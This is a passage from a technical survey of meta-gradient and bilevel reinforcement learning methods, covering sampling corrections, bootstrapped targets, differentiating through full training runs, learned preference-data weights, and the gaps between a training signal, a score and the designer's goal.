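What most algorithms lack, in their analysis, is a separate correction for the way $\eta$ changes the data. Suppose the first update gives $\theta'$, the agent collects a batch $D'$ with that policy, and a second update on $D'$ gives $\theta''$. If $R(\tau)$ is the task return of an episode $\tau$ played with $\theta''$, the meta-gradient is

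$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\Big(\nabla_{\theta''}\log P(\tau;\theta'')\,\nabla_\eta\theta''+\nabla_{\theta'}\log P(D';\theta')\,\nabla_\eta\theta'\Big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual derivative through the updates, with the data held fixed. The second is the sampling correction, which pushes $\eta$ toward values that make the batch $D'$ more likely if that batch led to a good policy. In the lever example, the bonus makes batches with many lever pulls more likely. Differentiating through ten sampled updates without this correction would still miss the bonus's effect on how quickly the agent learns the levers.

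The two papers disagree mainly because they define the correct meta-gradient differently. Liu and colleagues compare their estimates with the meta-gradient for exact inner updates, while Vuorio and colleagues use the one for sampled updates. In both cases the plain method ignores how the policy affects its own future data. This effect appears in the Hessian for exact updates and in the sampling correction for sampled updates. Agents have to learn from samples, so the sampled version describes their situation better. Liu and colleagues accept this for MAML but point out that the sampling correction is very noisy and that estimates for exact updates can work better in practice.

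Vuorio and colleagues tested the methods on a bandit, a problem with one decision per episode, by tuning an early and a late learning rate. Starting from a good pair, the learning rates drifted away when tuned with the uncorrected estimate, and also when tuned with one that estimated the Hessian of the exact update. With the sampling correction, they settled at the optimum.

But the correction adds up contributions from every episode in the batch, so its variance grows as the agent uses more data for each policy update. The unbiased estimate over the full 79 updates had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the uncorrected one-step estimate, which had the lowest variance of all. In a grid world, the correction seemed to help when the algorithm looked a few updates ahead, but it made learning very slow when the algorithm looked further.

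### What remains with one update and a learned reward

When the algorithm tunes only a reward and differentiates through one update, it needs neither a Hessian nor a sampling correction. It samples the batch for that update using $\theta$, which it treats as fixed, so $\eta$ cannot influence the data. If the score comes from a new episode, the one-step derivative is an unbiased estimate of how $\eta$ affects the average score after one sampled update. The estimate has compositional bias only if the target is the score after an exact update. LIRPG's estimate is biased because it reuses the training episode for the score.

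MAML needs a Hessian even with one inner update. Beikmohammadi and colleagues examined a version that omits it. This version can converge to points where the true meta-gradient is not zero, and the meta-gradient's size at those points grows with the inner step size.

Treating the starting parameters $\theta$ as fixed removes the need for Hessians and sampling corrections, but the effects they describe remain as part of the short-horizon bias. This simplification is still used, for example by Cho and colleagues in RAPO.

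### A value function trained under the tuned discount

The score's gradient can also be wrong, even when the designer has chosen the right score. Agents that bootstrap estimate later rewards with a value function, the network that predicts returns. In *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) found that methods for tuning the discount factor were using the wrong value function for these estimates.

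The score uses a fixed discount factor $\gamma'$, so its estimate should be $r+\gamma' V^{\gamma'}(s')$, where $V^{\gamma'}$ predicts returns discounted by $\gamma'$. But the algorithms used $r+\gamma' V^{\gamma}(s')$, where $V^{\gamma}$ is the agent's value function, which had learned to predict returns under the tuned discount factor $\gamma$. Tuning $\gamma$ therefore also changed the estimate used to evaluate it.

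If $\gamma$ is lower than $\gamma'$, this estimate undervalues later rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 2, but only 20 steps after the next state. With $\gamma'=1$, the second action is twice as good. A value function trained with $\gamma=0.95$ values it at $2\times0.95^{20}\approx0.72$, so the score ranks the first action higher. The meta-gradient then provides no signal to raise $\gamma$ and may lower it, which makes the value function undervalue later rewards even more. With $\gamma=0.97$, the estimate would be 1.09, and the score would rank the actions correctly.

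Bonnet and colleagues demonstrated the failure on Discounting Chain, a toy environment in which the agent's first action determines how long it waits for a reward. They started $\gamma$ at 0.95 and set $\gamma'$ to 1. To exclude errors in learning the value function, they gave the agent the exact values for its current $\gamma$. With those values in the score, the agent could not raise $\gamma$ and settled on the short-sighted policy. When the score used values for $\gamma'$ instead, the agent raised $\gamma$ and learned the best policy. Both results held across ten seeds.

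In practice the agent has to learn both sets of values. The fix is to give the value network a second output, trained with the fixed $\gamma'$ and used only for the score. Training this output doesn't change the layers it shares with the first, so it doesn't affect the agent's ordinary learning. On a six-by-six version of Snake, where $\gamma$ started at 0.8, agents with and without the second output both reached the maximum return, but those with it raised $\gamma$ faster and learned sooner. The starting values in both experiments were deliberately low to make the bias more visible, so the effect may be smaller when $\gamma$ starts close to $\gamma'$.

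A learned reward could contaminate the score in the same way. If the score's value function were trained on the learned reward, the score would be higher for actions that lead to high learned rewards, whether or not they earned any task reward. LIRPG avoids this by using a separate predictor of the task return.

### Looking ahead without differentiating every update

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a cheaper way to take later updates into account. The algorithm first makes $K$ inner updates, often just one, and keeps the information needed to differentiate them. It then carries on training for another $L-1$ updates with the current training signal and takes one last step on the measured score. The resulting parameters $\tilde\theta$ serve as a fixed target. The outer update changes $\eta$ so that the first $K$ updates would have brought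 the policy closer to that target:

$$\eta\leftarrow\eta-\beta\,\nabla_\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\tilde\theta}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_K(\eta)}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The derivative passes through only the first $K$ updates, so looking further ahead adds no more Hessian factors. The name extends the earlier sense of bootstrapping, in which an agent learns from its own predictions, to tuned parameters that learn from where their own updates lead. The ordinary meta-gradient is the special case where the target is one small step on the score and the distance is the squared difference between parameters.

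The target shows only where training is heading under the current $\eta$. In the lever example with no bonus, the agent enters the room 46% of the time after one update and 38% after ten. Matching a target ten updates ahead would therefore lower the bonus, the same mistake the one-step derivative makes. After 20 updates the agent has learned which lever to pull and enters 48% of the time, so a target that far ahead would raise the bonus slightly.

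Flennerhag and colleagues also found that the horizon could be too short or too long. They tuned how strongly training encouraged random actions in a grid world with one good and one bad item, whose rewards swapped every 100,000 steps. Short horizons made the agent short-sighted, and very long ones kept it from adapting after a swap. Ordinary meta-gradients did not clearly benefit from differentiating through more updates. For the same total horizon, a bootstrapped target did better with fewer updates to differentiate through.

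The largest test used 57 Atari games and a strong agent that already tuned its settings with one-step meta-gradients. The agent's median score was about 350% of a human player's. Replacing its outer update with a bootstrapped one whose target was a single step ahead ($L=1$) raised the median to about 500%. Also matching the value function raised it to 520%, and extending the target to $L=4$ raised it to 610%. Each figure comes from three seeds.

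Flennerhag and colleagues attribute only about 30% of this improvement to the longer horizon. They attribute about 45% to the optimiser used for the target's last step and 25% to the way of measuring distance. *Learning Large-scale Neural Fields via Context Pruned Meta-Learning* (2023) also reports gains unrelated to the horizon. Bootstrapped targets made training more stable and more accurate for networks that represent signals such as images, even when the number of updates in training matched the number in use.

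The last step on the measured score is essential. If a learned reward is the same for every action in every state, updates that use only that reward leave the policy unchanged on average. Without the last step, the target would then equal the current policy and the distance between them would be zero, even though the agent had learned nothing. Flennerhag and colleagues found that training could break down when the whole target came from the tuned updates.

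The target is therefore only as good as the score used to compute that step. When Bonnet and colleagues tested a bootstrapped agent on Discounting Chain, it failed just as the ordinary agent had, until they used a separate value function to compute the score.

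## Differentiating through longer training

Long meta-gradients are noisy in reinforcement learning partly because each policy update changes the experience from which the agent learns next. Models that learn from a fixed set of examples don't have this problem, and researchers can now differentiate a final score through their entire training run. In reinforcement learning, some researchers instead assume that the policy has finished learning and calculate how the finished policy would change with the reward, which avoids differentiating through the updates.

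### A complete training run

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, showed how to compute the exact derivative of a trained model's score with respect to the settings of its training, for models with up to two billion parameters. Let $\theta_t$ stand for everything that training carries from one update to the next, which means the model's parameters and the optimiser's running averages. Each update is a function $\theta_{t+1}=h_t(\theta_t,\eta)$, and $J(\theta_T)$ is the score after the last of $T$ updates. The calculation starts with the score's gradient at the end of training, $g_T=\nabla J(\theta_T)$, and works backwards:

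$$g_t=g_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\theta_t},\qquad \frac{dJ}{d\eta}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial\eta}$$

The vector $g_t$ measures how a small change in the model after $t$ updates affects the final score. Multiplying $g_{t+1}$ by $\partial h_t/\partial\eta$ gives the effect of the settings at one update, and the sum adds up these effects over the run. With $T=1$, the only term is LIRPG's derivative. In longer runs, $\partial h_t/\partial\theta_t$ contains a Hessian, but because the program works backwards, it can multiply vectors by that matrix without building it.

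Training produces the states in forward order, but the backward calculation needs them in reverse. Saving them all is rarely practical. With the common Adam optimiser, the state of a billion-parameter model is three billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so saving the states from 1,000 updates would take 12 terabytes.

REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then repeats the last segment, dividing it into $k$ shorter ones in the same way, and keeps subdividing the last segment until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory. It calculates their part of the derivative, deletes them, and moves on to the states before them. Repeating a segment must give exactly the same result, so the order of the data and all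 other random choices must stay fixed. For 1,000 updates and $k=10$, REPLAY stores about 30 states at a time and does the equivalent of about three training runs in addition to the original.

Even an exact derivative can be useless for improving the settings. With standard training procedures, Engstrom and colleagues often got derivatives that were infinite or didn't help. They traced this to the final model's erratic response to small changes in the settings, so they looked for training procedures with a smoother response. They tested smoothness by training a model three times, shifting the settings by the same small amount between runs, and checking whether each parameter moved in the same direction after both shifts. For an image classifier, widening the network, making the last layer's outputs smaller and moving the normalisation layers made the response smoother but slightly reduced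 accuracy.

In one application, they chose training examples for the language model Gemma-2B from a pool of about 270,000. The number of copies of each example is a whole number, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. They instead calculated how the final model's loss on a few sample problems would change if they added a tiny amount of each example at one point in training. Then, for a random selection of examples, they added a copy of each one predicted to lower the loss, removed a copy of each one predicted to raise it, and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model trained on the whole pool scored 35.2% and 41.2%, and an earlier selection method, LESS, reached 35.2% and 41.8%.

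In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues tuned a whole learning-rate schedule for the loss at the end of training. This is directly relevant to short-horizon bias, which Wu and colleagues had demonstrated with learning rates. Starting from a constant rate, the schedule performed as well after 50 outer steps as the best of more than 1,000 schedules tried in a search. But the outer steps must run one after another, while a search can try many schedules at once. Engstrom and colleagues advise against using the method for settings that consist of only a few numbers.

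The derivative can also be used to make a model worse. Engstrom and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of its training images. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

### Learned weights for preference data

Differentiating through long training runs is most useful when there are too many settings to search over, such as a separate weight for every training example. In reward modelling, a network learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and its outputs then serve as the reward for training a language model. The weights on those examples therefore shape the reward.

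In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) gave every comparison in the training data an adjustable weight and tuned the weights to reduce the reward model's loss on a small, carefully labelled target set. They usually divided each training run into ten segments. The reward model trains through one segment with the current weights, then the algorithm differentiates the target loss at the end of the segment with respect to those weights and adjusts them for the next segment. At the end of the run, the reward model restarts from its initial parameters with the comparison weights learned so far.

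Like LIRPG, the algorithm treats the model at the start of each segment as fixed, so it ignores some long-term effects. But each segment is a tenth of a run, or about 120 updates (with 155,577 comparisons in batches of 128), compared with LIRPG's single update.

In the main test, the training data came from users of Arena, a platform where people compare responses from different language models. The target set contained 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding that qualified people had judged or that had a verifiably correct answer. On another 6,796 comparisons of this kind, the reward model's loss was 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. The strongest alternative was TRAK, which estimates how much each training example helps on the target set. Discarding the examples that TRAK rated lowest gave a loss of 0.619.

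These differences are modest in absolute terms. A model that gave both responses a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693. Always giving the preferred response a 54% chance would result in a loss of 0.619, and 56% would result in 0.578. Each selection result comes from a single run. But the learned weights did best on all four training sets that Driss and colleagues tried, by 0.025 to 0.041. Driss and some of the others work at Hiddenweights, and most of the rest work at Arena, which released the data, so both organisations may have an interest in the results.

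Performance was significantly worse when the segments were close to a single update, which Driss and colleagues think may explain some earlier failures of learned data weights. On a smaller set of 30,000 comparisons, they also tested differentiating through the whole run against differentiating through each of its 234 updates separately. After at least four training runs, the whole-run version had the best loss for the compute it used. This is evidence of short-horizon bias in a model with half a billion parameters, though only in supervised learning.

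Another experiment by Driss and colleagues shows why it can help to keep the training signal separate from the measured score. They wanted a reward model that ranks language models as people do. They averaged its rewards for each language model's responses and compared the resulting ranking with one based on human choices, using rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Reward model trained on | Weights tuned for | Rank correlation |
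|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | None (equal weights) | 0.541 |
| Comparisons | Loss on comparisons | 0.565 |
| Ranking | None (equal weights) | 0.325 |
| Comparisons | Ranking | 0.625 |

Using the ranking only to tune the weights gave the best result, and training directly on it gave the worst. A ranking contains little information about any individual response, so it makes a poor training signal, but it can still show which comparisons are worth learning from. The three methods trained on comparisons came in the same order when the researchers repeated the test with nine other groups of held-out language models, with median correlations of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.95.

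Tuning the weights takes a lot of computation, but doing it once with a small model may be enough. Weights learned with the half-billion-parameter reward model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Driss and colleagues also replaced the separate weights with a learned formula, which has 4,609 parameters and calculates a weight from the text of a comparison. The formula could therefore weight comparisons that were not used in tuning. In the ranking task, a formula learned from 50,000 comparisons and applied to all 92,000 raised the correlation from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 achieved with separate weights.

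### The derivative of a finished policy

If a policy trains until it can't improve any further, its final parameters may no longer depend on the route it took. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, described reward learning in these terms:

$$\max_\eta\ J^{ex}(\theta^*(\eta)),\qquad \theta^*(\eta)=\arg\max_\theta J^{in}(\theta,\eta)$$

Here $J^{in}$ is the return that the policy trains on, and $\theta^*(\eta)$ is the best policy for the learned reward with parameters $\eta$. At this optimum, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J^{in}$ is zero. It must still be zero after a small change in $\eta$, once the policy has adjusted to the new reward. This condition gives the derivative of the finished policy:

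$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\eta}=-\big(\nabla^2_\theta J^{in}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\eta\nabla_\theta J^{in}$$

The corresponding derivative for one update is $\alpha\,\nabla_\eta\nabla_\theta J^{in}$. At the same policy, the two formulas differ only in their first factor, which is the step size $\alpha$ here and the negative inverse of the Hessian in the other.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and trains on $J^{in}=-\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\eta)^2$, where $h$ measures how sharply the return curves. The best $\theta$ equals $\eta$, so once training is finished, the derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $\eta$ is 1 regardless of $h$. After $n$ updates with a step size of 0.1, the derivative is $1-(1-0.1h)^n$.

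| Updates | Steep direction ($h=1$) | Shallow direction ($h=0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Finished policy | 1 | 1 |

The one-step derivative captures a tenth of the eventual effect of $\eta$ in the steep direction and a thousandth in the shallow one. Wu and colleagues' test problem had the same imbalance. But the derivative of the finished policy can also be misleading if training stops early. After 100 updates, an agent has hardly moved in the shallow direction, so the best reward for that agent may differ from the best reward for one that trains indefinitely.

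Inverting the Hessian is impractical for a large policy network, so Zhang and colleagues trained the policy to respond to changes in the reward. They gave it the weights of the reward network's last layer as an extra input, which scaled and shifted the signals in the policy's last layer. During training, they added random noise to these weights so that the policy would learn suitable behaviour for a range of similar rewards. The derivative of the score with respect to $\eta$ then passes through the policy's input, and the algorithm doesn't need to differentiate through any updates.

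They tested this on simulated robots in MuJoCo with the normal, undelayed task rewards. Averaged over five runs, the method's final performance beat that of PPO and LIRPG on every task, though it sometimes learned more slowly at first. LIRPG did not improve on PPO's final performance and was at times unstable. It had done better in its original tests, where task rewards were delayed and a learned reward could help more.

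The new method's success may have another explanation. Because the policy receives $\eta$ as an input, changing $\eta$ immediately changes its behaviour. The outer update can therefore raise the score by adjusting the policy directly, even if the reward becomes no better as a training signal. A comparison with PPO can't separate this direct effect from an improvement in the reward.

### Optimal policies that change smoothly

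In reinforcement learning, a further problem is that the optimal policy can change abruptly as the learned reward changes. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, with learned rewards of 1 and $\eta$. For every $\eta$ below 1, the best policy takes the first action, so its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is zero. The best policy switches to the second action when $\eta$ passes 1, but the gradient doesn't help find that jump.

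The usual remedy is to reward the policy for keeping some randomness. Its training objective then includes its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a weight $\tau$. For a single decision, the best policy chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta_a/\tau}$, which changes smoothly with the rewards. The derivative of the score with respect to $\eta_a$ is

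$$\frac1\tau\,\pi^*_a\,\big(\text{score of }a-\text{average score}\big)$$

In the earlier example with three actions, A, B and C had scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, and all the learned rewards were zero. With $\tau=1$, the formula gives −0.178, 0.022 and 0.156, exactly three times the one-step meta-gradient. The proportions agree because the policy in that example started with equal probabilities. When it started by choosing C only 1% of the time, the one-step meta-gradient for C almost vanished. The derivative of the finished policy is still 0.156, because a policy that has finished learning no longer depends on where it started. (The agent still has to finish learning, which may take a long time if it rarely tries C.)

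With longer sequences of decisions, the best policy has the form $\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\tau}$. $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable return from state $s$, including the entropy bonus, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return after first taking action $a$. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\eta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac1\tau\big(\nabla_\eta Q^*(s,a)-\nabla_\eta V^*(s)\big)$$

This formula contains no Hessian. Its terms are also fairly easy to estimate, because a small change in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its return. A change in $\eta$ therefore alters $Q^*$ only through the rewards, and $\nabla_\eta Q^*$ is the discounted sum of the reward derivatives that the agent would collect. The agent can learn to predict this sum the same way it predicts an ordinary return.

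A policy network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extended the method to such networks and proved that the resulting error depends on how far the trained policy is from the ideal form. They also proved an upper bound on the data required, which grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by about four. The best earlier bound for comparable methods grew as $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the error multiplied it by eight.

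### Comparing two policies

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Hessian by training two policies. The first maximises the learned reward plus the entropy bonus. The second maximises the same sum plus the measured score multiplied by a small number $w$. The algorithm raises the learned reward for whatever the second policy does more often than the first, and lowers it for whatever it does less often.

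The three-action example shows why this works. With $\tau=1$ and $w=0.1$, the first policy chooses each action with probability 0.333, and the second chooses them with probabilities 0.316, 0.335 and 0.349. Dividing the differences by $w$ gives −0.176, 0.019 and 0.156, which are very close to the exact derivative. A smaller $w$ would make the approximation more accurate, but in practice the agent has to estimate the differences from samples, and dividing by a smaller number magnifies the sampling noise.

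Earlier methods of this kind typically trained both policies almost to completion before each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues update the reward and both policies together, and let the policies learn faster than the reward changes. They also reduce $\tau$ over time, since a policy with a permanent entropy bonus solves a slightly different problem. On a ten-by-ten grid, the outer level set the position of a goal and the policy learned to walk to it. Gradually reducing $\tau$ gave a better final result than either of two fixed values.

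The method provably converges to a point where the derivative for the original problem, without the entropy bonus, is zero, though this may not be the best reward. The upper bound on the amount of data needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, so halving the error could take about 1,000 times as much data. With a fixed entropy bonus, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$. The method may need much less data in practice.

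The proof also assumes that the Hessian is invertible, even though the algorithm never calculates it. The Hessian can't be invertible for the policies in the analysis, which have a separate logit for every action in every state. Adding the same number to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian is zero in that direction. Fixing one logit per state would remove this problem, but the assumption would still be strong.

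### Reward models that anticipate training

Preference learning is one of the main intended uses of these methods. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between responses that a language model wrote before being trained on the reward. That training changes how the language model responds, and the reward model may be less accurate on the new responses. In the bilevel version, the score is how well the reward model predicts preferences between responses from the finished policy. The derivative therefore accounts for how changing the reward model changes those responses.

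Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a language model to write cheerful tweets. The language model and the reward model were both small four-layer networks, and a rule-based program rated sentiment in place of human judges. The resulting tweets scored considerably higher on sentiment than those from the standard procedure, which trains the reward model first and then keeps it fixed. The bilevel method also did better than one that updated the two models in turn but ignored the reward's effect on the policy.

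This is far from how current language models are trained. The researchers also set the entropy bonus to zero for the experiment, so their convergence proof doesn't cover it. Predicting preferences is an indirect measure of success. The reward model's predictions can become more accurate because the policy writes pairs of responses that are easier to tell apart, even if the responses are no better.

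### When the policy's reward is unknown

All these methods require knowing the reward that the policy trains on. A designer who chooses that reward knows it, but someone trying to influence independent agents, such as human drivers, usually doesn't. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*. In their version, the outer level tunes the environment or another agent's policy instead of the learner's reward, which it estimates from the learner's behaviour.

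Behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward, because potential-based shaping changes the reward without changing the best policy. This ambiguity is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning. But when the outer level changes the environment, the derivative depends on the returns the learner expects in different states, and shaping can change those returns by any amount.

Kusaka and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by observing the learner in several environments. The outer level already changes the environment at every step, so these observations require no extra work. They proved that combining the estimates removes the error if the environments differ enough and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their experiments, the method performed about as well as one that knew the true reward. It sometimes did better, because its way of stabilising the estimates also prevented extremely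 large derivatives, which helped it avoid poor local optima.

### Treating a training run as an episode

An agent with limited training time may never reach an optimum, and if several policies are equally good, it is unclear which one to differentiate. Under constraints such as safety limits, a small change in the reward or in a limit can also shift the best permitted policy abruptly. Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, therefore define the score by the policy that a particular training algorithm returns, whether or not it is optimal.

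They obtain a derivative by making the rewards random. Suppose the learned reward always lies between −1 and 1 and is currently 0.2. The policy doesn't receive 0.2 but either 2, with a probability of 55%, or −2, with a probability of 45%. The average is still 0.2. The parameters $\eta$ now influence training only through these probabilities, and once the outcome of every random choice is known, so is the final policy. The derivative of the average score is

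$$\nabla_\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J^{ex}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(J^{ex}-c\big)\sum_j\nabla_\eta\log P_\eta(B_j)\Big]$$

where $B_j$ is the outcome of the $j$-th random reward and $c$ is the score of the policy before training. This is the policy-gradient formula with a whole training run as the episode and the random rewards as the actions. If a run ends with an unusually good policy, the update makes the rewards that occurred in it more likely. Pappalardo and colleagues used a similar idea when they treated the reward function as a second agent.

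The formula covers every consequence of a reward, including its effect on the experience the agent collects later. It therefore has no short-horizon bias and needs no separate sampling correction. It also works when the updates have no useful derivative.

But the method is very noisy. Replacing a reward of 0.2 with 2 or −2 makes the policy's own training harder, and a single final score is the only evidence of which of the many random rewards in a run helped. Saxena and Aggarwal show that their upper bound on the squared size of the estimates grows in proportion to the length of the run. Longer runs also use more data and require smaller steps in the outer update. Together, these effects give an upper bound on the required data that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^8$ when the inner and outer levels have the same permitted error, so halving that error could take about 256 times as much experience.

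## The training signal as a proxy, and when an inaccurate reward helps

A meta-gradient gives the effect that adjusting the training signal would have on the measured score, whether through one policy update or a whole training run. The calculation does not include the intended goal, so tuning a training signal is a form of proxy optimisation, and it can go wrong in two places.

### Two gaps

The signal–score gap is how much score a policy loses by training on its current signal instead of the best one available. For the bird that trained only on eating, this gap was about 408 worms. The score–goal gap is the difference between what the score measures and what the designer wants. For example, an office robot scored on errands can finish all of them and still be a nuisance in the corridor.

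Each outer step follows the score's gradient, so the outer update addresses the gap between the training signal and the score, but it has no information about the gap between the score and the designer's goal. Suppose one designer cares only about errands and another wants a pleasant office, but both score the robot by counting errands. They get the same meta-gradients and end up with the same reward.

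The signal–score gap concerns the score that the trained policy achieves. A learned reward can look nothing like the score and still produce the policy that scores best, as the bird's learned reward did.

### How pressure from the score reaches the policy

A designer might hope that a policy can't learn to exploit the flaws of a score it never trains on. A short derivation shows why this hope is misplaced. Let $\eta$ be a list of learned rewards, and write the inner update as

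$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha M\eta$$

Each column of the matrix $M$ is the direction in which one of the rewards pushes the policy's parameters. (In LIRPG the task reward adds a constant to this update, which makes no difference below.) If $g=\nabla J(\theta')$ is the gradient of the measured score at the updated policy, the chain rule gives a meta-gradient of $\alpha M^\top g$. An outer step of size $\beta$ changes the rewards by $\alpha\beta M^\top g$. Repeating the inner update from the same $\theta$ with the new rewards gives

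$$\theta'_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha M\big(\eta+\alpha\beta M^\top g\big)=\theta'+\alpha^2\beta\,MM^\top g$$

So the outer step moves the policy along the score's own gradient, rescaled by the matrix $MM^\top$. To first order, the score changes by

$$g\cdot\alpha^2\beta\,MM^\top g=\alpha^2\beta\,\lVert M^\top g\rVert^2$$

which is never negative. The matrix can stretch the gradient in some directions and shrink it in others, and single parameters can even move against their own entry in $g$, but the step as a whole can't point downhill.

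The earlier example with actions A, B and C fits this formula exactly. With three equally likely actions, $MM^\top g$ equals $g/9$, so an inner step size of 1 and an outer step size of 10 should move the logits by 10/9 times the score's gradient. For C, this gives a change of $1.11\times0.156=0.173$, which matches the table.

Meta-gradients are slow to promote rare actions because the rescaling can be severe. When the policy chooses A and B 49.5% of the time each and C only 1% of the time, the score's gradient is about 21 times as large for B as for C. Multiplying by $MM^\top$ increases the ratio to about 24,000.

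The number of reward parameters limits the pressure. Each change in the policy is a combination of the columns of $M$, so a signal with seven adjustable numbers can push the policy in at most seven independent directions per update. *AMFT* adjusts only the weight on imitation, so it can push in only one. A reward network with thousands of parameters hardly limits the pressure, and even a signal with few parameters can move the policy a long way over many updates, because $M$ changes as the policy does.

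The same algebra describes the score–goal gap. Suppose the gradient of the intended goal is $g^*$ and the score's gradient is $g=g^*+f$, where $f$ comes from whatever the score gets wrong. The outer step then changes the goal by

$$\alpha^2\beta\,\big(\lVert M^\top g^*\rVert^2+M^\top g^*\cdot M^\top f\big)$$

The first term is never negative. The second can have either sign, and if it is negative enough, the outer step makes the policy worse at what the designer wants while raising its score. The algorithm receives only the sum $g^*+f$, so it can't separate $g^*$ from $f$.

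### When the conditions fail

The guarantee depends on three conditions: both inner updates start from the same $\theta$, the gradients are exact, and the steps are small.

LIRPG does not meet the first condition, because it applies the new rewards to the next update instead of using them to repeat the last one. If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the matrices for the last and next updates, the extra movement is $\alpha^2\beta M_2M_1^\top g$, which can lower the objective unless the two matrices are close to each other. MetaOPD repeats its trial update, so it matches the derivation more closely.

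If the estimate of $g$ contains an error, so does the step, and an error that opposes the true gradient strongly enough will lower the score. (An error that comes from reusing the same few episodes to judge many signals is harder to notice, because the estimated score still rises.)

With large steps, the curvature of the score also matters. If the curvature is at most $L$ in every direction and the largest eigenvalue of $MM^\top$ is $\lambda$, the score is certain to rise when $\alpha^2\beta\lambda L<2$. Above this limit, the policy may overshoot.

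Linearity is convenient but not essential. When a network computes the rewards, or when the tuned quantity is a discount factor, $\alpha M$ becomes the derivative $D=\nabla_\eta\theta'$ and the policy moves by $\beta DD^\top g$ to first order. The same holds for several inner updates if $D$ is taken through all of them. In every case, the score that rises is the one measured after the last update that the derivative covers. A one-step meta-gradient points toward a higher score after one update but may point toward a lower score after ten, as it did for the agent with the two levers.

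### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumption that a language model judged by a score should be trained on that same score, and that any departure from it is a defect. The paper compares a proxy reward, which trains the policy, with a "ground truth" reward, which judges it. These correspond to the training signal and the score in this report.

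Their analysis uses a softmax policy that makes a single choice among a set of outputs, with exact gradients and very small steps. In the simplest case every output has its own logit, and the logit of output $y$ then changes at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's proxy reward and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An output gains probability when its reward is above average, and likely outputs gain or lose much faster than rare ones. Shang and colleagues use this to sort errors in the proxy reward by their effect on the ground truth reward during training.

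Some reward errors are harmless. If a poor output should have a reward of −0.5 but gets −0.9, and the average reward is already higher than both, training drives the output's probability toward zero either way. Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces also make little difference, because their effect is scaled by $\pi(y)$. The theorem behind this second claim is weak, however, because the probability it permits for these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore matter in a longer one. When the rewards differ by as much as 2, the theorem guarantees that two policies stay within 0.01 of each other in total variation distance for one unit of time only if the affected outputs start with a combined probability below about one in two million. For two units, the limit is roughly 20,000 times lower.

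A familiar kind of harmful error gives a bad output a higher reward than the best one, so a policy that maximises the proxy does badly. Shang and colleagues describe a less obvious harmful error, in which a bad output gets a reward above the current average but below that of the best output. This can stall learning for a long time, even though the best policy under the proxy is still the right one.

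Conversely, giving a mediocre output too low a reward can speed up learning when the policy is more likely to produce that output than the best one.

### How a mediocre output stalls learning

In controlled experiments, Shang and colleagues gave the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre output 0.8 and all the others −1. A policy trained on these true rewards first concentrated on the mediocre output and stayed there. When they changed the mediocre output's reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. The delay under the true rewards was longer when the best output was rarer at the start. Training on samples instead of exact gradients gave similar results.

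To see why this happens, suppose the rewards are the same and the policy starts by choosing the best output 1% of the time, the mediocre one 92% and a single bad one 7%.

| | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Initial probability | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Rate of change of the logit, true rewards | 0.003 | 0.114 | −0.117 |
| Rate of change of the logit, mediocre output at −1 | 0.020 | −0.018 | −0.001 |

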